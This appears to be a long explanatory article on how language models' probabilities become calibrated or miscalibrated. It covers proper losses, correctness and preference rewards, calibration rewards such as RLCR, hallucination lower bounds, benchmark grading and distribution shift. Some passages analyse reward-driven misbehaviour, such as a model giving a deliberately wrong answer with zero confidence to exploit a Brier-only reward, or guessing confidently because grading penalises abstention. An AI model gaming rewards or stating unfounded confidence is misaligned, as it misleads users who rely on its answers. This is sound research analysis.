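A further experiment tested the explanation without using any correct answers. For five Qwen2.5 base models and each of the three answer styles, the researchers trained a small add-on to the network to predict the model's own final answers from a GSM8K question alone. For step-by-step solutions, the add-on had to predict the final number without working through the reasoning. The researchers measured its error as the KL divergence between the model's distribution of answers and the predicted one. Models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated, as expected from the theory. The test covers one model family and one question set, but it suggests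 that a developer could get an early indication of semantic calibration before marking any answers.

### Why preference and reward training remove the guarantee

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which minimises log-loss on example answers. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. In maths and coding, it can come from a program that scores correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0.

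Such a reward is not a proper loss. Suppose there are many questions on which the model can only tell that answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. Log-loss is lowest if the model gives A a probability of 60%. Under the correctness reward, choosing A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time earns

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

on average, while always choosing A earns 0.6. So the reward pushes the model towards giving A every time, with an agreement of 100% and an accuracy of 60%.

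Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, analyse a single question for which the checker has the correct answer. The expected reward is the total probability of all correct responses, and they conclude that the best policy puts all its probability on one of them. However, spreading it over several correct responses gives the same expected reward, so the reward allows this collapse without requiring it. The collapse does no harm on the training question, because the response is correct, but on new questions the model may be just as certain and wrong.

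Developers often add a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the starting model q. The best distribution is then proportional to

q(y) × exp(reward of y / β)

With β = 0.5, an answer that starts at 60% probability and has a reward 1 higher than the only alternative ends up at 92%. The formula doesn't ensure that such an answer is right 92% of the time. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers and is designed to produce the same kind of distribution without a separate reward model.

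Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the other two, both trained with a proper loss, were better calibrated. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it fits the theory, as does the overconfidence they found in many other instruction-tuned models.

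Supervised fine-tuning can also harm calibration. Its log-loss trains a model to match the example answers, and if another model wrote them, their frequencies may not match the truth. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites a 2023 analysis that identified instruction tuning and synthetic data as main causes of miscalibration. It also cites evidence that the reward models used in preference training give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

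### Measurements on post-trained models

In a prominent early case from 2023, the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4 gave well-calibrated probabilities to the answer options on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. After post-training, the model's calibration on the same questions was much worse.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that chat models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than agreement among ten sampled answers. On TriviaQA, using stated probabilities instead of agreement cut the expected calibration error from 0.140 to 0.068 for ChatGPT and from 0.078 to 0.024 for GPT-4. Asking for several candidate answers with a probability for each also helped. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, ChatGPT's error was 0.256 with agreement, 0.234 when it stated one guess and 0.065 when it listed four. However, Claude 1's calibration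 on SciQ was worse when it stated its confidence in one guess than when agreement was used. None of these models had special training in stating probabilities.

More recent results are less encouraging. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. Average calibration error, measured from the probabilities of the answer tokens, was 6 percentage points for the base models and 19 for the instruction-tuned ones. The instruction-tuned models' error rose to 22 when the prompt used the chat format, which marks user and assistant turns, so most of the increase came from the training rather than the format. Accuracy improved by about 5 points overall.

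Asking the models to state their confidence as a percentage didn't fix their calibration. The average error of the stated figures was 39 points for the base models and 61 for the instruction-tuned models in chat format. These numbers aren't comparable with those of Tian and colleagues, because the models had to rate all four options in turn, including three wrong ones, not just their own answer. They do show that these models often state high confidence in wrong answers they are given.

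The same researchers found that a model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They placed identical answers in either the assistant's turn or the user's. When the answer was in the assistant's turn, the model's confidence, stated as a percentage, was 18 points higher on average, and its calibration error also rose by 18 points. When the model instead used verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high", confidence rose by 27 points. Showing the model its own answer as if the user had proposed it therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining.

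Training on correctness rewards can raise a model's confidence while reducing its calibration error. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with such a reward. Its average confidence on AIME24, a set of competition problems, rose from about 88% to over 98%. Yet over five maths benchmarks, its calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248 with token-based confidence, and from 0.435 to 0.372 with stated confidence. Accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points, which closed part of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

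To show that overconfidence had nevertheless increased, the researchers used a measure that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362 with token-based confidence, but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 with stated confidence. By the paper's definition, this measure adds up only some of the terms in the calibration error, so it can't exceed the total, yet the reported 0.362 is larger than the reported total of 0.248. The rise in average confidence is more convincing evidence that overconfidence increased.

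### Adding a proper score to the reward

If the trouble is that the reward isn't proper, one remedy is to add a term that is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this in a method called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, gives an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its reward is

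c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated probability q equals the true probability p that the answer is correct, and it is then p². Because p² grows with p, the model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability. If the model does state the true probability, the expected reward is 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being correct and 0.25 for one with a 50% chance.

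Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Log-loss, although proper, doesn't work as a replacement for the Brier score here. The expected reward of an honest answer would be

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is 0 at p = 0 but −0.19 at p = 0.5. Whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right, the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong one with a confidence of 0. A larger reward for correctness shrinks this region but never eliminates it. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper loss works if the correctness reward has enough weight.

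RLCR rewards calibration only in the model's stated confidence. A model that reports its true confidence has an expected reward of p², so it still does best by giving its most likely answer every time. RLCR therefore does nothing to restore the calibration of agreement among samples.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so that the correct answer would often be uncertain. The table gives results on HotpotQA itself.

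| Training | Source of confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Stated | 39.7% | 0.53 |
| Correctness reward | Stated | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Correctness reward | Answer-token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 |
| Correctness reward | Linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 |
| Correctness reward | Separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 |
| RLCR | Stated | 62.1% | 0.03 |

The base model's stated confidence is by far the worst, which shows that semantic calibration is a poor guide to stated confidence. The answer-token probability does badly because the model has usually settled on an answer during its reasoning and then just copies it. The separate classifier comes close to RLCR, but it requires training and running a second 7-billion-parameter model.

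On maths, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, the same as the classifier's, with almost no change in accuracy. On six question sets unlike HotpotQA, the model trained with RLCR on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained only on correctness.

Most of the improvement comes from the reward, not from the extra discussion of doubts. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip this discussion, its error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and it used fewer than half as many tokens. Asking the correctness-trained model to discuss its doubts reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

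A model's stated confidences can still be inconsistent after RLCR. If a question has one correct answer, the model's confidence in different answers should add up to no more than 100%. The sums were close to that on HotpotQA but often higher on other question sets, so the model sometimes expressed high confidence in contradictory answers.

### Accuracy costs and coarse numbers

Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy on the tasks they trained for, but Ma and colleagues did find a loss. On AIME24, their model trained with RLCR solved 32.8% of problems, while a model that was trained only on correctness and also stated its confidence solved 40.0%. AIME24 has only 30 problems, and the difference was much smaller across five benchmarks, at 56.5% for RLCR and 57.4% for the other model.

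They attribute this drawback to a conflict during training. The model tends to be more confident in its correct answers, so making those answers more likely also raises its average confidence, but an overconfident model has to become less confident to be calibrated. This is compatible with the proof for RLCR, which applies to the best possible policy and not to the training that leads towards it.

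Their alternative, DCPO, separately rewards the tokens of the answer and those of the confidence statement. The target for the confidence combines whether this answer was correct with the share of correct answers among eight attempts at the same question. DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy over the five benchmarks, with a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.139 for RLCR.

However, DCPO penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence and this target, and absolute error isn't a proper loss. Suppose the target's two parts have equal weight and the model is right 60% of the time, with no way of telling which attempts succeed. The target is then about 0.8 after a correct answer and 0.3 after a wrong one. Absolute error is smallest at the median, so the model does best by stating 80% rather than 60%. The paper's optimality theorem assumes a strictly proper loss, so it doesn't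 cover the reward DCPO uses, and the support for DCPO comes from its good empirical results.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that models state only a few different confidence values, even after training with revised rewards (RLCR or DCPO), and often give right and wrong answers the same value. Sampling the stated number also adds noise. If the true probability is 70%, a model that says 60% half the time and 80% half the time has an average squared error 0.01 higher than one that always says 70%.

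Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens for confidence and calculates it from their relative probability at a fixed position after the answer. This value is continuous and isn't sampled, so training can adjust it directly with a squared loss instead of sampling numbers and rewarding the good ones. The target is a mixture like DCPO's, but squared error is smallest at the mean, which in the example above is the correct 60%. Fan and colleagues report that CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods they compared, on both maths and code. They acknowledge that the mixed target pulls confidence towards the average for each question and so doesn't guarantee calibration for individual answers.

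Another approach is to broaden the range of confidence values the model states before reinforcement learning begins. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that when a model nearly always states the same few numbers, the reward has few examples of other values to reinforce. Its method, CalibSFT, first fine-tunes the model on a wider range of values derived from the model's own sampled answers. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the calibration reward to confidence that the model states during its reasoning as well as at the end.

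## Why a calibrated model still states falsehoods

A model with calibrated probabilities can still make things up. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

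A model with no information about a person's birthday that gives every date a probability of 1/365 is well calibrated. But an answer sampled from those probabilities is wrong 364 times out of 365. How often a calibrated model makes such errors therefore depends on how many facts are missing from its training data.

### Estimating the facts that are missing

The training data themselves provide an estimate. Suppose a source produces N statements of fact independently, and each statement is fact i with probability pᵢ. The chance that fact i never appears is (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ, so the expected total probability of the missing facts is

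Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ

The chance that fact i appears exactly once is N pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. Adding these up and dividing by N gives the expected share of statements whose fact appears only once:

Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − pᵢ in each term, and the second is larger by at most 1/N. So the share of facts seen once estimates the probability that the next fact will be new. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. With a million statements, there is a 99% chance that the estimate is within about 0.6 percentage points of the true probability.

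Suppose the training data mention people's birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million people have their birthday mentioned only once. Then about 20% of future mentions will be of birthdays that the data don't contain. The share of people whose birthday appears only once can be much higher than 20%. If the other 80 million mentions cover 5 million celebrities, it is 80%.

### The first lower bound

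*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) combines this estimate with a form of calibration that applies to the statements a model generates. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for every z, the statements it generates with probability z have an average probability of z in the source of the training data.

A model that only repeated birthdays it has seen would not be calibrated, because it would give a probability of 0 to all other birthdays, which make up 20% of what the source produces. About 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements therefore have to be about people whose birthdays it has never seen. It can only guess these dates, so about 19.9% of its birthday statements are false.

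In general, Kalai and Vempala prove that with at least 99% probability

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. They assume that every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and that the model writes without a prompt. They also assume that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that the training data give no reason to think one unseen statement likelier than another. Their example is who ate what for lunch, where and when. If half of the posts about lunches describe a lunch that no other post mentions, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

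The bound doesn't explain errors in arithmetic, which follows learnable rules, or errors about national capitals, which appear many times in training data. It also doesn't explain invented book and article references, since most publications appear on several web pages. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may cause the invented references.

For birthdays, this version of the bound is useless. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term alone is 300/364, or 82%. Kalai and colleagues fixed this in 2025 with a version for questions that each have one randomly chosen answer:

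error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where δ is a measure of miscalibration. With 100 million mentions and 20% seen once, the error rate is at least 18% minus δ. With one million mentions it is only about 8% minus δ, so the simple rule of "at least 20%" needs a lot of data. The rule can't be much improved, because they also describe a calibrated algorithm that errs at most about 20% of the time.

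### From writing to classifying

The 2025 bound comes from a more general argument that generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. Consider a test set in which half the texts come from an error-free training source and half are picked at random from E possible errors. Use the language model as a classifier that accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. If there are V valid texts, then

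error rate of the model's own text ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

Here δ is the difference between how often the model and the source produce texts that the classifier accepts.

To prove this, we consider the errors that the classifier accepts and then the valid texts that it rejects. Each accepted error makes up 1/(2E) of the test set, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/E, which is at least twice as much. If the source produces rejected texts with probability b, the rejected valid texts make up b/2 of the test set. The model generates rejected texts with probability at least b − δ. At most V/E of this probability is on valid texts, because there are at most V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The remainder, at least b − δ − V/E, is on errors. Adding the error probabilities from the two cases gives the bound.

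If a person's birthday isn't in the training data, no classifier can tell the right date from a wrong one, so any classifier gets half of the test cases about such people wrong. If 20% of all test cases are about such people, the overall misclassification rate is at least about 10%, and doubling that rate gives 20% again.

The argument also covers errors that aren't caused by missing facts. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it uses only "out of" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He". It gives the same probabilities in both cases, so if "her mind" and "his mind" are the only options, it errs at least half the time. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, probably because it processes tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that spells the word out first, counts letters reliably.

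### Why ordinary training keeps the miscalibration term small

We can adjust the model by multiplying its probability of every text the classifier accepts by s, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. As with the reweighted answers in semantic calibration, the slope of the average log-loss at s = 1 is the model's probability of producing an accepted text minus the source's. The absolute value of this slope is δ, so if δ isn't zero, some s other than 1 would lower the log-loss. A network that can represent this adjustment is therefore likely to have a small δ after ordinary training.

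Log loss also penalizes a model that avoids unfamiliar facts. If 20% of birthday statements concern unseen people and the model assigns only 1% of its probability to those statements, its average loss is 0.43 nats per statement higher than if it had assigned them 20%.

A small δ is a weak requirement. A model that gives all texts the same probability has a δ of zero, and so does the true distribution, which contains no errors. The theorem shows only that a model with a small δ must err wherever it can't distinguish valid text from invalid.

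### Saying "I don't know"

Neither bound makes hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those tools cover and reply "I don't know" to the rest. It would never hallucinate, but it wouldn't be calibrated in the sense of the theorem.

Miscalibration makes a lower error rate possible but does not ensure it. In the birthday example, suppose the source always gives a date. A model that repeats the dates in its training data and answers "I don't know" for everyone else makes no errors. The classifier accepts all of this model's answers but only 80% of the source's, so δ is 20 points and the lower bound falls to zero. A model that instead answers "1 January" for everyone missing from its training data also has a δ of about 20 points, but it is wrong about 19.9% of the time.

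Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't stop a base model from stating falsehoods, because the model only learns how often people write the phrase, as it does with stated confidence.

The calibration in these theorems also differs from calibration of stated confidence. A model that abstains on every unseen birthday and says it is 99% sure of the others can be right 99% of the time when it says so. But it generates dates less often than its training source does, so it is miscalibrated in the theorems' sense. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use this sense in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* when they write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated".

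### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but most benchmarks discourage abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors. In a talk called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala argues that post-training makes hallucination worse when it penalises abstentions as much as errors.

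OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA. A small GPT-5 model answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how errors will be scored. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and an abstention scores 0, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

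p − (1 − p) t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is above t. A penalty of 1 point makes it worth answering when p is above 50%, and a penalty of 3 points when p is above 75%.

The 2026 paper tests how scoring affects a simple method for reducing hallucination. A model answers each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table shows the average scores when the prompt doesn't mention how answers will be scored.

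| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score with penalty of 1 | Same score with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every score that penalised errors, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check helped at every penalty, including zero. But at zero the researchers changed the method so the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

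Although the models were told the rule, they followed it poorly. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question. A model can also abstain often without abstaining on the right questions, as the title of *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) suggests. That study counts a reasoning model's reply as an abstention if the model runs out of tokens before finishing its reasoning, so its abstention counts need careful interpretation.

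Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests with unstated rules are closer to ordinary use. They also leave out partial expressions of doubt, such as "I would guess".

### Objections to the bounds

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question whether calibration itself causes hallucinations. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it generates a statement absent from its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a calibrated model that is missing many facts must innovate. But any model that innovates will probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated.

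A calibrated model still states falsehoods because few unseen statements are true and the model can't tell which ones are. If one unseen statement in a million is true and 10% of the model's output is unseen statements, then only 0.00001% of its output is expected to be both new and true, and nearly all of the 10% is false. This explains why the model that always guesses 1 January does no better than the calibrated one. Abstaining avoids these falsehoods by replacing new claims with a stock phrase.

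One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds needs fewer assumptions about how likely unseen facts are, but it weakens as the training set grows and eventually becomes vacuous, which left open whether enough data could eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bounds don't weaken in this way, so more data helps only if it reduces the amount of innovation.

All of these results depend on facts being arbitrary. Sums are not arbitrary, so a model that has learned arithmetic can correctly write one that nobody has written before. Many real facts are partly predictable, and Kalai and Vempala accept that their assumptions may not hold for these. They also suggest that documents containing several related facts might make hallucination less likely than in their model. InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) notes that not everyone agrees on what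 a hallucination is. In Kalai and Vempala's model, a statement is true if the source could produce it and false otherwise.

### Tests of the predicted relation

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025; journal version February 2026) reports the first experiments on the bound. Miao and Kearns trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They varied the share of facts that appeared only once by changing how often facts were repeated. As this share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

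The slope of one half is consistent with the bound, because miscalibration also rose and the bound subtracts it. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relation varied with the type of model, its size and the data, so one can't calculate a model's hallucination rate from the share of facts seen once. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), which builds on the bound, cites their simulations as agreeing with the prediction.

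They also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some of the training examples, in some cases as few as 5%. This shifted probability towards facts the models had seen and reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. Developers usually do the opposite and remove duplicates from training data, which increases the share of facts that appear only once.

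These experiments used bigram models and language models fine-tuned on artificial biographies, where the researchers controlled how often each fact occurred. Repeating them on a web-scale training set would require counting each fact in every wording. Kalai and Vempala also warn that their form of calibration may be intractable to measure for many models.

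## What distribution shift does to the guarantees

A language model's low log-loss and good calibration are averages over one distribution of cases. After release, users bring a different mixture, perhaps with more questions in Tamil, about recent news, or about one company's products. Distribution shift is a difference of this kind between the cases used to train or test a model and the cases users bring to it. How much of a guarantee still holds depends on which cases become more common and whether the same input still leads to the same outcomes.

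### How much the excess loss can grow

Let w(x) be how many times as common a context x is in use as in training:

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

Suppose that what follows each context still has the same true distribution. The model's excess log-loss on x, written KL(x), is then the same as before, and only its weight in the average changes:

average excess in use = Σ p_use(x) KL(x) = Σ p_train(x) w(x) KL(x)

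KL(x) is never negative, so if no case is more than C times as common in use as in training, the average excess loss in use is at most C times the average in training. If C is 5, an excess of 0.01 nats per token in training can grow to at most 0.05 in use.

Without a cap C on how many times more common a kind of prompt can be in use than in training, a low training loss does not guarantee a low loss in use. Suppose a kind of prompt makes up one in a million training cases, and the model's excess loss on it is 10 nats. It adds 0.00001 nats to the average training loss, which no developer would notice. If the same kind of prompt makes up a tenth of use, it adds a full nat. Here C is 100,000, and if the model has no other excess loss, its excess loss in use is exactly C times its excess loss in training, the most the bound allows. If a kind of prompt occurs in use but never in training, C is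 infinite, and even very bad predictions on it add nothing to the training loss. Someone who deliberately looks for such prompts can make them as common in use as she likes.

A cap on every ratio is a strict condition. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) also considers a weaker one, which limits only the average of w² over the training cases. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

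average excess in use ≤ √(average w² × average KL²)

with both averages over training cases. In the example, the average of w² is about 10,000 and that of KL² is 0.0001, so the bound is again 1 nat. But a developer who knows only the average loss doesn't know the average of KL².

Calibration error has no bound of this kind, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. The model in the earlier example always gives its top token 70% and is right 90% of the time on news and 50% on chemistry. When chemistry rises from half of the cases to four-fifths, C is only 1.6, but the model goes from perfectly calibrated to overconfident by 12 percentage points. If the model is equally likely to be right on every case within a subject, its excess log-loss on whether the top token is right falls from 0.102 to 0.093 nats, while the calibration part of that loss rises from 0 to 0.032. The calibration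 part rises because the shift turns some of the grouping term, the loss from treating different cases alike, into calibration error.

### When only the inputs change

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines covariate shift as a change in how common different inputs are, while the probability of each outcome given the input stays the same. A model that had learned these probabilities exactly would therefore need no correction, however the mix of inputs changed.

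Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a version of this for models trained on limited data. They assume realizability, meaning that some setting of the model's d parameters gives the true probabilities. With enough training examples, minimising ordinary log-loss then gives, with high probability,

excess loss in use ≤ constant × Tr(I_use I_train⁻¹) × ln(d/δ) / n

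where n is the number of examples and δ sets the allowed chance of failure. The matrices I_use and I_train are Fisher information, which measures how much a typical case reveals about each parameter. With no shift, the trace (Tr) equals d. If one parameter matters 1,000 times as much in use as in training, and the parameters don't interact, its contribution to the trace rises from 1 to 1,000.

This bound needs no cap on w(x). It is consistent with the rare-prompt example, which concerned any model with a low average loss. Here the same parameters govern common and rare cases, so a model can learn about the rare cases from the common ones. Ge and colleagues also prove that no other method does better by more than a constant factor.

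They argue that large modern models are expressive enough to make realizability approximately true, but their worked examples are linear regression, logistic regression and phase retrieval (recovering a signal from measurements that lack its sign), which are far simpler than a language model. When realizability fails, ordinary log-loss is no longer the best choice. For example, the logistic regression described earlier gave probabilities from 19% to 81% to events with a true probability of 50%. If all the cases in use have x between 0.5 and 1, the model gives them 75% on average. The same family contains a model that always predicts 50%, but training on the old mixture of cases doesn't select it.

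### When the base rate changes

The other standard kind of shift changes how common each outcome is. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that predicts disease from symptoms. The disease is more common in some places than in others, but symptoms are the same everywhere among people with the disease, and likewise among people without it.

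Suppose that half of the patients at one clinic have the disease, and that the model correctly gives a patient with certain symptoms a 70% chance of having it. At another clinic only 10% of patients have it. To correct the forecast, multiply the probability of each outcome by its new base rate divided by its old one:

disease: 0.7 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.14

no disease: 0.3 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.54

Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 0.14/0.68, or about 21%. The patient's symptoms are the same, but a much larger share of people with those symptoms are healthy at the second clinic. Even a perfect model of the first clinic would be badly overconfident at the second. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that even the best possible classifier for the old cases needs this correction.

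On the logit scale, the correction adds the same number to every forecast, here −2.2. It requires knowing the new base rate, which an algorithm by Saerens and others estimates from new cases without known outcomes. The algorithm starts with a guess, uses it to correct the forecasts, averages the corrected forecasts to get the next guess, and repeats. Alexandari and colleagues note that the algorithm requires calibrated probabilities, and they find that it works very well if the developer recalibrates the network first.

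For a language model, the outcome might be whether an answer is correct. *Shared Doubt* (2026) tested probes that predict this, training them on some languages and applying them to others. The probes' calibration transferred best between languages in which the model was about equally accurate, probably because the base rate of correct answers changed less.

A fall in the overall rate of correct answers from 50% to 10% isn't enough to identify which kind of shift has occurred. If users are asking more hard questions, and the model can recognise them as hard, a forecast of 70% may still be right for the easy ones, and reducing it to 21% to account for the lower overall rate would make it worse.

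### When the facts change

The relation between input and outcome can also change in an arbitrary way. For example, a model may correctly assign 99% probability to the name of a country's prime minister before an election puts someone else in office. Knowing which questions have become more common cannot correct the resulting error, and old outcomes may mislead. Correcting it requires giving the model the new facts or updating its forecasts as new outcomes arrive.

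*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' activations contain some information about which facts have changed. A linear probe distinguished changed facts from others with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95 across six models. AUROC is the chance that a random changed fact scores higher than a random unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers controlled for the year in the question, because facts can be out of date only for years after the training data end, and a probe could otherwise succeed by detecting the year alone. Their estimates are less certain for newer models, which have had fewer years in which facts could change. A high AUROC also doesn't mean that this information affects the confidence the models state.

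### Reweighting old cases

If only the inputs change, a developer can use old labelled cases to estimate how a model will do on new ones. Weighting each old case by w(x) turns an average over the old distribution into one over the new. In the news and chemistry example, the weights are 0.4 and 1.6, and the weighted accuracy is

0.5 × 0.4 × 90% + 0.5 × 1.6 × 50% = 58%

which is the true figure for the new mixture. The same weights can go into the training loss. In the logistic regression example, training on the reweighted cases would select the model that always says 50%.

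The weights are usually unknown, but one can estimate them without any new outcomes by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, with equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an input an 80% chance of being new, the estimated weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Roth proves that for a quantity between −1 and 1, such as the difference between outcome and forecast, errors in the weights throw the estimate off by at most the average error in the weights.

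That average error can be large. For the prompt that goes from one in a million cases to one in ten, the correct weight is 100,000. A sample of a million old cases has a 37% chance of containing no such prompt, and the estimate then misses the entire extra nat. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) cites evidence that reweighting can be fragile even when the shift seems minor, with results that vary a lot and depend on how one estimates the weights. Reweighting is even harder for text, because a classifier may distinguish old prompts from new ones almost perfectly, which makes most weights close to zero and a few enormous.

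### Multicalibration and the shifts it covers

Multicalibration is a way to prepare for many possible shifts in advance by requiring calibration within each of many groups, which may overlap. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applies it to language models. Without it, a model's confidence could be too low on US state capitals and too high on academic citations.

A standard algorithm, which Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) describe in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, starts from any confidence score. It looks for the combination of group and stated probability with the largest value of

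(share of cases) × (stated probability − actual frequency)²

and replaces the stated probability there with the actual frequency. Then it repeats the search. Each correction lowers the Brier score by exactly this amount. In the news and chemistry example, changing 70% to 50% on chemistry lowers it by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02.

The theorem about shift, which Roth takes mainly from work by Kim and others, replaces groups with a class H of functions h(x) that give each case a weight. A predictor is multicalibrated to within α if, for every h in H,

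Σ Pr(output is v) × |average of h(x)(y − v) when the output is v| ≤ α

where the sum runs over the stated probabilities v, and y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not. A group is the special case in which h is 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else.

If w belongs to H, we can set h = w in the formula. Weighting old cases by w gives averages over new ones, so the left-hand side becomes the ordinary calibration error in use, which is therefore at most α. If w isn't in H but some h in H differs from it by e on average over the old cases, the error in use is at most α + e. Both bounds assume that the relation between input and outcome stays fixed, so they don't cover new base rates like those in the clinic example, or changed facts.

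When the groups are separate topics, the guarantee covers shifts that change how common each topic is but not the questions within it. If the calibration error is at most 2 percentage points within every topic, it is at most 2 points on any mixture of them.

A predictor calibrated by topic can still become miscalibrated if the mix of questions within a topic shifts. Fedorova and colleagues calibrated a predictor of whether Qwen3-8B's answers are correct, using topics as groups. For computer-security answers with 70–80% confidence, the average confidence was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% for answers where the model had considered several plausible options in its written reasoning, and 90.6% for the rest. These figures imply that answers of the first kind made up about 39% of the total. If that share doubled and nothing else changed, accuracy would fall to about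 59% while confidence stayed near 76%.

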